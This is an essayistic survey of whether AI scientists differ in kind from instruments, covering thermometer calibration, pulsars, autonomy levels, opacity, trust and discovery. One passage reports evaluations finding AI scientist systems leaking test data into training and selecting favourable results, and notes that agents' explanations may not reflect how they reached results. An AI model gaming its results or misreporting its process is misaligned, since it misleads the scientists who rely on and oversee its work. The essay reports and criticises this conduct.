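# Are AI systems that do science different in kind from scientific instruments?

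## What a thermometer does, and what the comparison with AI asks

A scientific instrument is a device or procedure that turns a state of the world into a reading whose meaning people have settled beforehand. Examples include thermometers, balances and radio telescopes. Since the 2000s, researchers have also built computer systems that combine several steps of research. Such a system proposes a hypothesis, chooses an experiment to test it, runs the experiment in software or with laboratory robots, analyses the data and revises the hypothesis. These systems are commonly called AI scientists, but people who build and study them disagree about whether they are scientists.

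Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls AI scientists integrated scientific agents and denies that they are enlarged prediction programs. King has a stake in the question because he led the work on Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. Indrė Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, starts from measurement and reaches a more cautious conclusion. She argues that programs that learn from data now do part of the inference that scientists used to do. This makes the distinction between instrument and agent less clear, but in her view it gives no reason to credit the programs with intentions or understanding.

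A laboratory trusts its thermometer because someone has calibrated it, using known temperatures to establish what its readings mean. If an AI scientist is an elaborate instrument, a more extensive version of that check should be enough to justify trusting it. If it is something else, people may need other grounds for believing its results, and other rules about who gets credit for a finding and who is responsible for a mistake.

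### How a mercury thermometer works

A mercury thermometer is a glass bulb with a very thin tube rising out of it. Mercury fills the bulb and the lower part of the tube. When the bulb touches something warmer, heat flows into the mercury until the two are equally warm. Mercury expands more than glass when heated, so it rises in the tube. The tube is so narrow that a tiny change in volume makes a visible change in height.

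So far there is only a length. To get from length to temperature the maker needs two fixed points, meaning two conditions that anyone can reproduce and that always have the same temperature. On the Celsius scale these are melting ice and water boiling at standard pressure. The maker puts the bulb in melting ice, waits for the column to stop moving and marks its height, L₀. Then the maker does the same at the boiling point and marks L₁₀₀. For any other height L, the temperature is

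T = 100 × (L − L₀) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀)

Suppose a thermometer's ice mark is at 20 mm and its boiling mark is at 220 mm, and the column stops at 94 mm when the bulb is under a patient's tongue. The column is 74 mm above the ice mark, and the two marks are 200 mm apart. Since 74/200 is 0.37, the temperature is 37 °C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes indications from measurement outcomes. In this sum, the 94 mm is an indication, a fact about the state of the instrument, and the 37 °C is a measurement outcome, a claim about the patient. Getting from the first to the second takes assumptions, for instance that the bulb stayed in place long enough and that the glass hasn't changed shape since the maker marked it.

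A thermometer's designer decides that it will measure temperature, what range it will cover, and what each mark means. A mercury thermometer, for example, can't measure below about −40 °C, where mercury freezes. The designer does not decide the reading, which has to change with the temperature for the thermometer to measure anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula from the engineer Ludwik Finkelstein for the information that a reading y carries about a state x. It is log [p(x given y) / p(x)], or roughly how much more probable the reading makes that state. Suppose a nurse thinks the patient's temperature could be any tenth of a degree from 35.0 to 41.9, with all 70 possibilities equally likely. A reading that singles out one of them carries log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits, while the painted stick carries none.

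A person chooses what a thermometer measures but does not determine the reading. People sometimes say that an instrument only reports what they asked for, much as Ada Lovelace remarked that a computing machine does what we know how to order it to do. For a thermometer, this is true only of the question. A machine could therefore produce many surprising answers without ever having chosen a question.

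### What the scale took for granted

The formula has a claim about nature buried in it, namely that mercury expands by the same amount for each degree. How would anyone check that? The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang wrote a book largely about this difficulty. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives Chang's "problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" meaning "to do with laws") in four steps:

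1. An investigator wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so the investigator infers it from something observable, Y, here the length of the column.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, X = f(Y).
4. Testing that law would take known values of both X and Y, and nobody has independent values of X.

Scientists faced this problem in practice. Thermometers containing different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 only because their makers had marked them to, and they disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one with alcohol read 44 and one with water read 26. Scientists had no thermometer known to be correct to check them against.

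Jean-André De Luc tried to get round this in 1772 by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water. The mixture should end up halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. The mercury thermometer gave 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whatever its starting temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, based on a rival theory of heat, and said the mixing experiments were of little use until someone had settled the question. De Luc's test of the thermometer therefore depended on a theory of heat that would itself have required a thermometer to test.

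In results from 1847, Henri Victor Regnault applied a minimal test that Chang calls comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer gave 350 °C, a mercury thermometer in one kind of crystal gave 360.5 °C and one in ordinary glass gave 354 °C. Two air thermometers holding air at different densities, however, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. This agreement doesn't prove that the air thermometer is right, since instruments can agree on a wrong value. Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside the air apparatus to correct for the air in its connecting tubes. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the correction was small and the test concerned only whether the final readings agreed.

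The fixed points were also unreliable. George Adams, instrument-maker to George III, made a thermometer with two boiling points marked on it, and in 1776 the Royal Society set up a committee to make recommendations about fixed points, according to a University of Cambridge page on the history of boiling. Water can heat past its usual boiling point without boiling. According to NYU's notes on an earlier chapter of Chang, the remedies were to leave the dissolved air in the water, use a slightly dirty vessel and, on Henry Cavendish's advice, hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) quotes Chang's conclusion that if good fixed points "do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured", and adds that this does not make the boiling point a mere convention. People learned how to arrange vessels, pressure and steam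 to keep the boiling point constant.

Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains it, inquiry starts from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct the starting point. The freezing of mercury is a good example. Johann Georg Gmelin's thermometer once read −120 °F in Siberia because the mercury had frozen. Other thermometers were needed to establish where mercury stops being usable. In 1837 Claude Pouillet put the freezing point at −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, which works by electric current. According to NYU's notes, six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that.

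The thermometer also relies on assumptions, which people spent generations working on, so relying on assumptions doesn't set AI systems apart from instruments. Žliobaitė draws a better contrast. A classical instrument applies a rule that its makers specified in advance and justified with a physical model. A learned instrument, such as a program that estimates a physical property from an image, gets its rule from training data, so the choice of data becomes part of the measurement. The argument about f(Y) is mostly settled by the time someone uses a classical instrument, but the user of a learned one may not be able to find out what f is.

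### The pulsar on the chart recorder

An instrument built to answer a fixed question can still detect something nobody was looking for. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell was a PhD student at Cambridge, running a new radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed to identify quasars (compact, very distant radio sources) by how their signals flicker. As she describes in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (Bell Burnell, 1979), pen recorders put out 96 feet of paper chart a day and she read all of it by hand. After a few hundred feet she could tell flickering sources from man-made interference. Six or eight weeks in, she noticed a bit of "scruff" that looked like neither, and realised she had seen it before, from the same patch of sky.

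According to Bell Burnell's lecture slides, the unusual signal took up about a quarter of an inch in 400 feet of chart, or about one part in 19,000. Weeks of attempts at a faster recording produced only receiver noise. Then, at the end of November, the pen drew a row of pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Hewish at first thought they must be man-made. A second telescope with its own receiver picked them up, which ruled out an equipment fault. Bell Burnell soon found another pulsing source in a different part of the sky, and these were the first pulsars discovered.

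The recorder drew the scruff exactly as it drew everything else. The whole signal was on the paper, so in one sense the instrument detected a pulsar. But the trace was odd only to someone who had learned what ordinary traces looked like and who remembered an earlier one. Bell Burnell says the team decided at first not to computerise the output, partly because they didn't yet know how the telescope behaved and partly because a person can recognise signals of different character, which is difficult to program a computer to do. The second reason was about programming in 1967. It doesn't rule out a later program that flags strange traces, and the equipment would then do some of the noticing.

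Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, argue from this case that a discoverer doesn't need deep expertise in the field, because Bell Burnell could tell that the trace was different before she could explain it. They add that crediting an AI system with a discovery is not the same as calling it a scientist. They may understate what she knew, though. By her own account, she had already learned what interference looked like, and she knew that flickering should be weakest at night, when this source passed over. She therefore had expertise in the instrument and the sky's normal behaviour, even if not in collapsed stars.

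### Five points of comparison

"Is it an instrument?" combines several questions. With the chart recorder, for example, the designers set the question but a student did the interpreting. The table separates these points for a thermometer, a thermostat controlling a heater, and an AI scientist of the kind King describes.

| | Thermometer | Thermostat | AI scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The designer and the user | The designer; the user picks a target temperature | People set the goal or the field; the system may set smaller questions |
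| Who fixes the form of the answer? | The designer: a number on a scale | The designer: heater on or off | People supply the language for hypotheses; the system composes them |
| Who chooses the next measurement? | The user | Nobody; the sensor runs all the time | The system, from the actions people allow |
| Who interprets the result? | The user | The designer, in advance, by a rule | The system first, then people |
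| What does the output do to the world? | Nothing until someone acts on it | It switches the heater | It may start another experiment, or it may only produce a text |

A thermostat's output has a physical consequence, meaning an effect on matter, equipment or people that follows without a person deciding on it. It even works in a loop, since the heater warms the room and the warmer room changes the next reading. Yet the thermostat investigates nothing, so acting on the world without supervision can't be what makes a system more like a scientist. Physical consequence does change the harm an error can do. A wrong thermometer reading does no harm until someone believes it, while a thermostat stuck at "on" will heat an empty house for a month. King makes the same point about laboratories that take commands from language models (programs that produce text, here instructions, by predicting what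 comes next): a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command can break equipment or put people in danger.

The last column is the least settled because systems differ so much. According to King, people still choose the field for most current systems and largely determine the instruments, materials, objective and permitted actions. Few systems invent a new experimental technique or decide for themselves which problems are important.

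### Degree and kind

Two things differ in degree when one has more of a property that both have. A thermometer marked in tenths of a degree, for example, gives finer readings than one marked in whole degrees. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, or when people need different grounds for trusting them, giving them credit or assigning responsibility for what they do.

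One argument is that the differences between scientific instruments and AI systems, however large, are all differences of degree, because a series of small steps connects them. The series could run from a thermometer to a thermostat, a program that fits curves to data, a robot that picks its next experiment, and finally a language-model agent (a program in which a language model plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results). With enough intermediate cases, each system would add only a little to the one before it.

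A continuous series between two things doesn't rule out a difference in kind. A newly hatched tadpole has no legs and a frog has four, though no one could name the minute at which the legs arrived. The same goes for the part of the definition about grounds. An adult can sign a binding contract and a five-year-old can't, but the law sets a particular age because it needs one, not because judgement leaps on that birthday. A continuous series does show that there will be unclear cases close to any line someone draws. It also means that anyone who claims a difference in kind has to name the new property or the changed grounds, and can't simply point at a gap.

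A gap between AI systems and scientific instruments wouldn't be enough to make them different in kind. A digital thermometer shares almost no working parts with a glass one, and no series of gradual changes turns one into the other, but people check both against the same fixed points and trust both for the same reasons.

Under this definition, Žliobaitė's position implies a change in kind for trust but not for responsibility. People remain responsible for endorsing scientific claims. But calibration and replication, though still necessary, are no longer sufficient once an instrument has learned its rule from data, because they may only show how it behaves on data like the data it learned from. If that is right, the grounds for trust change even for learned instruments that nobody would call AI scientists.

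### King's six levels of autonomy

Autonomy, in this setting, means how much of the research process runs without human intervention. King's survey, from August 2026, grades it from 0 to 5. One investigation, into how heat affects the growth of yeast, can illustrate the whole scale:

- Level 0, no scientific autonomy. The program does only the calculation someone requests. A researcher has fifty growth measurements and asks for the average.
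- Level 1, task autonomy. The program does one bounded task and people interpret the result. It takes all the measurements and finds the temperature at which the yeast grew fastest.
- Level 2, workflow autonomy. The program links several tasks but people keep stepping in. It reads the literature, suggests that a certain gene limits growth in the heat and proposes three experiments. A researcher picks one, runs it and types in the results.
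- Level 3, closed-loop autonomy. The results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it, inside a question and a space of options that people have set. A robot searches for the best mix of temperature and sugar between limits someone typed in.
- Level 4, research-programme autonomy. People give a broad goal, a budget, ethical limits and points for review. Told to find out why heat kills yeast, the system breaks this into smaller questions, tests them and writes up its conclusions.
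- Level 5, open-ended scientific autonomy. Nobody mentions yeast. The system identifies heat tolerance as an important problem, invents a new way to study it and carries the work through.

King warns that the levels don't measure intelligence or scientific merit. Important discoveries can come from a system at Level 3, and one at Level 5 can turn out work that is wrong or hardly matters. A very capable system may also have a low level because its owners supervise it closely for safety or legal reasons. King therefore wants people to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, the significance of the results, and risk. The levels also apply only to research, so a thermostat gets no credit for running untouched for ten years.

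King's survey suggests two places on this ladder where a difference in kind might lie. King writes that any break in the loop from knowledge to experiment and back "returns the system to the status of a tool". That would put the line at about Level 3, where people stop carrying results from one step to the next. Elsewhere King says that an AI scientist is more general than a self-driving laboratory (automated equipment plus an algorithm that selects, runs and analyses experiments within a set domain), because the laboratory may improve a yield without stating or testing a hypothesis. The two places differ, since the yeast robot at Level 3 closes the loop but has no hypothesis about why yeast does better at one temperature than another.

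## Philosophical argument about trust: readings, expert judgement and AI outputs

King's two candidates for a dividing line both depend on what a system does. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that people's grounds for trusting a system have already changed much lower on King's ladder, with programs that do one bounded task and choose nothing.

The argument is about deep learning, the method behind most current AI. A deep-learning model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. With two layers it looks like this:

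y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and y is the output. W and b are the weights, and σ is a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, that lets the formula fit curved relationships. Real models usually have many more layers. To train one, a computer puts examples with known answers through the formula, measures the error, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Training on labelled photographs can produce a rule for telling a melanoma from a harmless mole. The rule is stored in the weights without anyone having written it down, and people may not know what it is.

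Duede's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists can be justified in relying on the outputs of deep-learning models.
2. A record of past success isn't enough by itself to justify this.
3. Scientists trust an instrument because they have good reason to think a physical process links it to the world, or because they know the theory behind its procedure. Neither is true of a deep-learning model.
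4. Scientists trust an expert because someone can examine the expert's reasons. Nobody can examine a model's reasons, if it has any.
5. So the justification for relying on these models must be of some new sort.

This is an argument by elimination, so it fails if it leaves out an option or rejects one too quickly. It also needs premise 1, because without it someone could accept the other premises and conclude that nobody should rely on these models. Duede calls that conclusion too pessimistic, given what deep learning has achieved in science. Those achievements are a record of past success, which isn't enough justification under premise 2. This isn't quite a contradiction, because a record can be a sign that some justification exists without being the justification, much as someone's constant punctuality is a sign that they own a clock.

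Duede's argument covers only cases where scientists treat a deep learning model's output itself as a finding. If a model suggests a compound and a chemist then makes and tests it, the test provides the justification, so it doesn't matter how the model works.

### Why a good test score isn't enough

Scientists judge a deep learning model by its own results, because the record of deep learning in general doesn't help much when nobody has counted the failed attempts. The model's developers hold back some of the data during training, run the finished model on it and count the errors. If the model gets 98 of every 100 held-back cases right, they expect it to do about as well on new ones.

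That expectation assumes that the held-back cases represent the new ones. Duede points out that many real quantities have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, or normal distribution. In any distribution, half of all values fall within some distance of the centre. In a normal distribution, about one draw in 1,300 is at least five times that far out, and practically none are fifty times that far out. In a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of fat tails, the figures are about one in 8 and one in 80. A test set from a fat-tailed source can contain many extreme cases and still miss most of the kinds that exist.

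Training also doesn't single out one model. Many different settings of the weights can do equally well on the held-back data and then behave differently in use, which researchers call underspecification. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, retells a well-known example in which a program meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background. If all the wolves and none of the huskies in the test photographs stand in snow, a model that relies on snow and one that relies on muzzles will get the same score, but they will classify a husky in snow differently. Mercury and alcohol thermometers once had a similar problem, because they gave the same readings at their fixed points but different ones in between.

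Someone who could see which model relied on snow could throw it out, but epistemic opacity prevents this. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined the term in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't then know every element of the process that matters for justifying its result. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A digital thermometer is opaque to most nurses but not to the engineer who designed it, and a nurse could learn how it works. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to someone if, because of their nature, they could never know all those elements.

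Humphreys attributed the opacity of computer simulations to their speed. He thought a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. This wouldn't work for a deep-learning model. Anyone with the file can read every weight, and a very patient person could do all the arithmetic by hand, but they still wouldn't know whether the model was using the snow. Duede describes what is missing with a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. People can know how a program ran on a particular occasion without knowing what high-level rules it follows or how its code carries them out.

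### Two ways of trusting an instrument

A Geiger counter detects radiation with a tube of gas that has an electric field across it. A particle of radiation knocks an electron loose from the gas, and the field speeds that electron up so that it knocks others loose. The resulting avalanche is large enough for a circuit to register. Duede calls the counter a physically mediated instrument. People trust it because they have good reason to believe that, when it is used within the right limits, radiation causes the signal.

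A deep-learning model also involves a chain of physical causes, since it runs on a computer and its input may come from a camera. But a person with a pencil could do the same calculation and get the same output. According to Duede, the reliability of the output therefore depends on the formula and not on any physical process. A digital thermometer also uses a formula, to convert an electrical signal into degrees. Duede allows for such mixtures of physical process and formula, and says that each part needs its own justification. People can justify the thermometer's formula by what they know about the sensor.

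That leads to his other class, theoretically mediated instruments, with computer simulation as the main example. A very small simulation is enough to show how one earns trust. Suppose tea at 80 °C is cooling in a room at 20 °C and loses heat in proportion to the difference, at a rate of 0.1 per minute. A program can move forward in steps of length Δt:

T(next) = T(now) − 0.1 × (T(now) − 20) × Δt

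With one-minute steps, the program calculates that the tea is at 74 °C after one minute and 68.6 °C after two. The exact answer after two minutes is 69.1 °C. The results differ because the program holds the rate of cooling constant within each step. Shorter steps reduce the error, and half-minute steps give 68.9 °C. Nobody could check a simulation with a billion steps line by line, but people know why the equation is a good description of cooling, why the steps approximate it, and when the approximation fails. Duede agrees here with Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who argued in 2009 that simulations don't need a new theory of knowledge.

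Deep learning looks like a good candidate for this class because a model is a procedure that people know how to carry out. But Duede argues that they don't know which principles the procedure uses, and so can't say when those principles apply. There is a reason for each term in the tea example, but the only explanation for a weight of 0.0371 in a model's fortieth layer is that training produced it.

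One response is that researchers may yet find the principles, which is the aim of much work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Duede replies that the methods available in 2022 were mostly local. They could show, for example, which pixels mattered for one photograph, but not what rule the model followed in general, and some were unreliable even for the single photograph. He adds that nobody had given a good reason to think the models contained general rules that people could understand.

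This reply is about the state of research in a particular year, so later work could overturn it more easily than any other step in the argument. He accepts that if someone found such rules, scientists could assess a deep-learning model as they assess a simulation. His difference in kind would then disappear for that model without any change in the model itself, so it would have been a difference in what people knew.

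### Trusting a model as an expert

Perhaps scientists trust a model as they trust a colleague. A physicist who can't follow a mathematician's proof can still rely on the theorem because the mathematician has a good reputation and reviewers have checked the work. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, meaning reasons to believe that good first-order reasons exist. Here the first-order reason is the proof, which someone must have examined even if the physicist relies only on the mathematician's reputation.

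He grants for the sake of argument that a model has reasons, but says that others still couldn't evaluate them. Methods that highlight the important pixels don't solve this problem, because they estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, and someone then has to infer the reason from those estimates. Scientists don't usually find out why a colleague believes something by working out what the colleague would have said to a different question.

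This objection works well against a model that returns only a label or a number, but less well against a system that returns an argument. A mathematician can check a proof written by a language model even if the written steps don't match what went on inside the model. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that a scientist's justification for a claim is public and doesn't have to resemble the thinking that led to it. She says that with an opaque program there may be no such independent justification. That is true of a bare classification, but a checkable proof does provide one. So an AI scientist that publishes its data, code and reasoning might meet the standard for experts where a simpler model that only labels images would fail it.

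This has a practical limit. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, reports that Luo and colleagues evaluated two AI scientist systems and found faults such as test data leaking into training and the selection of favourable results. These faults were easy to miss in the finished paper. Detecting them took the code and logs of the whole process, so only someone with those records and the time to study them could examine the first-order reasons.

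### What AlphaFold's confidence scores mean

AlphaFold, a deep-learning system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids in the chain and compares it with related chains from other organisms. It then predicts the positions of the atoms and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Mo says AlphaFold has predicted 200 million structures, far more than laboratories could check.

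The score is a forecast of how closely that part of the prediction will match the real structure, on a standard measure of local agreement. Researchers check it on proteins whose structures laboratories have already worked out. They group the amino acids by score (about 90, about 80, about 70 and so on) and measure how closely each group agrees with the laboratory structures. The forecast is accurate if the group that scored about 90 also reaches about 90 on the measure, and likewise for the other groups.

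This is calibration as thermometer makers do it, with known structures in place of known temperatures. Duede resists the comparison in a footnote, saying that researchers use experiments to calibrate some physical instruments, whereas deep-learning models are mathematical functions. That seems hasty, because researchers can also compare a function's outputs with known cases.

However, the check on AlphaFold gives less support for untested cases than the check on a thermometer does. A thermometer maker checks two points and relies on a law of expansion for the temperatures in between. No comparable law connects tested proteins to untested ones. The score therefore describes average accuracy across proteins like those checked, and a particular protein may be unlike them without anyone knowing. Mo cites Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), who found that even high-confidence predictions contain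 errors that the scores don't indicate.

She also cites He and colleagues' 2025 analysis of 74 structures of GPCRs, a family of cell-surface receptors. AlphaFold 3, a later version, got the receptors' overall shape right but was often wrong about where smaller molecules attach to them, which a drug designer would want to know. An argument like Duede's can show what sort of evidence would entitle a biologist to rely on a prediction, but someone has to compare the prediction with a measured structure to find out whether AlphaFold is right about a given receptor.

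### Thermometers before anyone understood heat

Scientists used early thermometers for generations while they disagreed about what heat was, which is a difficulty for the view that people trust thermometers because they understand them. Duede raises this himself, and says that for a long time the use of mercury thermometers relied on observed correlations between temperature and the expansion of mercury. He adds two other examples of processes that were opaque to everyone who used them. Astronomers used telescopes before they could explain refraction, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

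He answers that people could trust an instrument without understanding how it worked, as long as they had good reason to believe that some continuous physical process connected it to the thing they were measuring. Once tests had established the limits within which it worked, they could rely on it within those limits, since "mercury will always expand at the same rate when heated".

But an instrument maker in 1750 seems to have had no reason to believe this except that mercury thermometers had worked so far. That looks like the inference from past success that is insufficient according to premise 2. The belief wasn't quite true, as Regnault's comparisons showed, and people discovered its limits by testing. If testing without understanding was good enough for thermometers, then opacity alone can't disqualify deep learning.

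The remaining difference is that a thermometer's limits were easier to find than an AI model's. Only a few conditions affect a thermometer much, such as the temperature range, the pressure and the type of glass, and an experimenter can vary them one at a time. A модel given a small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels receives 10,000 brightness values, and nobody can test all their combinations. Experimenters could also learn a good deal about one thermometer by testing another, because both contained mercury. They learn less about a trained model by testing another with the same design and training data, since the two may have learned different rules.

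These differences are important, but they are matters of degree. A thermometer has fewer conditions to test, and its results generalize better. Duede's comparison of deep learning with simulation, where people do know the theory, is stronger than his comparison of deep learning with a thermometer.

### Replies that keep AI among the tools

Durán defends computational reliabilism, which he first set out with Nico Formanek in 2018. On this view, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, meaning one that produces accurate results most of the time. Nobody has to see inside the process, but according to Schmidt and Blatt's *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026), Durán and Formanek do ask people to give reasons for calling it reliable. The 2018 version lists four sources of such reasons: checks that the program does what its designers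 intended and matches the world, tests of whether small changes upset the results, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

Durán now sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, such as a low error rate; scientific practice, including whether the program properly uses the relevant concepts and theories; and scrutiny by a wider community, through debate and attempts to repeat results. An example shows why he wants more than the error rate. Two researchers claimed that their network could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán denies that it was reliable, because the figure came almost entirely from matching facial features between the training and test photographs, with no theory of what leads people to crime.

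Durán agrees with Duede that a good score isn't enough to justify trust, but they disagree about whether the additional grounds are new. Tests, background theory and criticism by other scientists also made people trust thermometers, so on Durán's account AI needs more of the usual evidence, not a new sort. A defender of Duede could answer that deep-learning models tend to have the least support from background theory, because nobody has put the relevant theory into them.

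Humphreys raised a different objection to reliabilism, that a high average success rate can obscure disastrous errors. If a face-recognition program picks out the right suspect 9,999 times in 10,000 but its one error sends an innocent person to prison, Humphreys thinks that error can be enough to stop calling the program reliable. Durán gives the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket as a real case. Its navigation software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On the faster Ariane 5, a number for horizontal velocity became too large for the 16 bits the software allowed, and the rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch.

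Durán adds conditions to meet the objection. One is to run the program again under similar circumstances. An error that doesn't recur may have been bad luck, such as a passing fault in the computation, while one that does recur is systematic. This test is of limited use for deep learning, because many trained models always give the same output for the same input, so nearly all their errors will count as systematic.

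He sets other conditions for systematic errors. If circumstances change, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. If a better test of reliability becomes available and the program fails it, they have to give up the old test. These rules are sensible for someone who has noticed an error, but the husky in the snow is a problem because the error may go unnoticed.

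Durán relies on people to catch errors that no existing test covers. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because medicines for her pets were listed under her name. He says that doctors should have checked her medical history, and that the judgement of the relevant community can sometimes override the other evidence. He accepts that this is partly a return to a view of knowledge centred on people.

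Schmidt and Blatt think the account should include people from the start. One of their examples is a rescue robot that labels objects on its operator's screen. A new operator may take the label "door, 100%" as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The same output leads to an unreliable belief in the first person and a reliable one in the second. They also argue that a process has to be more reliable when more is at stake. Neither point separates AI from instruments, however, since people can also misread a thermometer, and a nurse needs a more reliable one than a cook does.

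Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, classifies AI by what people design it for. An epistemic technology is one that people design for use in inquiry, to work on content such as data, through operations such as prediction and analysis. It must meet all three conditions. Alvarado notes that if helping people acquire knowledge were enough, a laboratory's coffee maker would count. AI meets all three, and on his account it does so more fully than other technologies.

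This classes AI as something people make for a purpose, but it doesn't settle whether they should trust it. Alvarado says that good reason to trust a method doesn't automatically carry over to a new technology based on it, and he is wary of arguments that rely on past success. He considers a comparison with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. In his view, a patient may accept such ignorance from a doctor, but a doctor consulting a radiologist would expect reasons. He also leaves open the possibility that some epistemic technologies are themselves agents. Calling AI a technology is therefore compatible with Duede's claim that trust in it needs new grounds.

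### Someone who can answer for the result

Koskinen shifts the question from whether an output is likely to be right to who is accountable for it. Modern research is too large for anyone to check everything, and scientists depend on work they couldn't assess even if they had the time. She argues, as do many others in her field, that this dependence requires trust and not mere reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by noting that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. A scientist whose colleague invents data has been betrayed, but one whose thermometer breaks has not, unless the manufacturer knew it was faulty.

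A scientist who doesn't understand an instrument trusts its makers to understand it, just as someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers. Koskinen argues that deep learning undermines this kind of trust. If a model is essentially opaque, its developers don't fully understand it either, so no one can take full and informed responsibility for how it works, and the model can't take responsibility itself. She calls such systems quasi-agents because scientists depend on them in a way they previously depended only on people, but can't hold them to account.

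Koskinen illustrates the problem with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colourful sticker that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. A scientist will notice if a program labels a seagull a toaster. If it makes a less ridiculous mistake, the scientist may not notice and has nobody to ask. Koskinen agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use these programs, but objects that it explains only why scientists rely on them and leaves out responsibility.

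Early thermometers are a problem for this argument too. Around 1750 nobody fully understood how a thermometer worked, but its maker could explain how they had marked the fixed points and be blamed for doing it badly. A model's developers can likewise answer for their choice of data, the tests they ran and the limits they stated. Koskinen's argument holds only if this accountability isn't enough and someone must also know everything relevant about the process itself.

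Her best support for this comes from decisions about values. A program that looks for melanomas has to trade missed cancers against needless operations. Its developers can choose the overall balance, but training determines which kinds of doubtful mole it flags. The program may miss more cancers on dark skin, and no one could explain that decision because no one made it. The developers would still be to blame if they hadn't tested for this.

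Mo observes that people can't fully explain their own reasoning either. She argues that scientists accept one another's explanations because people have reputations to lose, can be excluded for misconduct and can be questioned. AI agents have no reputation and nobody can punish them. They can answer questions, but their answers may not reflect how they reached their results. She proposes automatically recording everything an agent does and naming a person responsible for checking each of its contributions. If she is right, the grounds for trust change, because detailed records have to provide some of the assurance that reputation provides among people. Responsibility stays with people, as it does with an instrument.

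Žliobaitė thinks responsibility can also get lost among the people involved. Learned instruments take over inference from scientists, including decisions about what is signal and what is noise, and how strongly the data support a claim. These decisions depend on choices that the instruments' developers made, often without knowing much about the field. Large collaborations divide the work too, but each member can in principle defend the claims they sign.

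She worries in particular that a confidence score will replace the judgement it was meant to inform, as thresholds for statistical significance have. A biologist who publishes a structure because AlphaFold gave it a score of 92 has endorsed it, even without considering whether that score is meaningful for that kind of protein.

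## Philosophical argument about discovery: who or what can be said to find something

A biologist who publishes an AlphaFold structure takes responsibility for it, but that doesn't settle who discovered it. Nobody credits a thermometer with discoveries. If some AI systems make discoveries and instruments don't, that would be a difference in kind. Philosophers disagree about whether a discoverer needs a certain sort of mind.

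### Competence and self-knowledge

In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an in China turned up pieces of clay figures, which archaeologists then identified as part of the Terracotta Army that guards the tomb of the first emperor. In 2004, Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler, Farish Jenkins and their teams dug up *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with a flat head and a mobile neck, after years of searching rocks in the Canadian Arctic for an animal between fish and four-legged land animals. Duede and Friedman use the two cases to bring out a common intuition that the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery while the farmers only came across something. Both finds changed their fields, so the difference isn't their importance.

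According to Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, the finder's abilities make the difference. She regards discovery as an achievement that takes competence and self-reflection, and concludes that current AI models can help with discoveries but can't make them independently. Duede and Friedman quote two principles from her paper:

- The competence principle says that a finding should express, or at least have some link to, the finder's competence in the field. The competence may show in the reasoning that led to the finding, or in the finder's ability to explain afterwards why it matters.
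- The meta-reflection principle says that the finder should also have some insight into that competence, including its limits.

The palaeontologists meet both conditions, but the farmers meet neither. In another of her examples, a Roman child who fell through a hole into the remains of Nero's palace also meets neither.

An AI model might fail the competence principle because its output may depend on accidental features of the data, like the snow behind the wolves. Since the model is opaque, people often can't tell whether it does. But as Duede and Friedman point out, this uncertainty is a reason to suspend judgement about the model's competence, not to deny it. Nobody doubts August Kekulé's competence as a chemist, although he supposedly got the ring structure of benzene from a dream about a snake.

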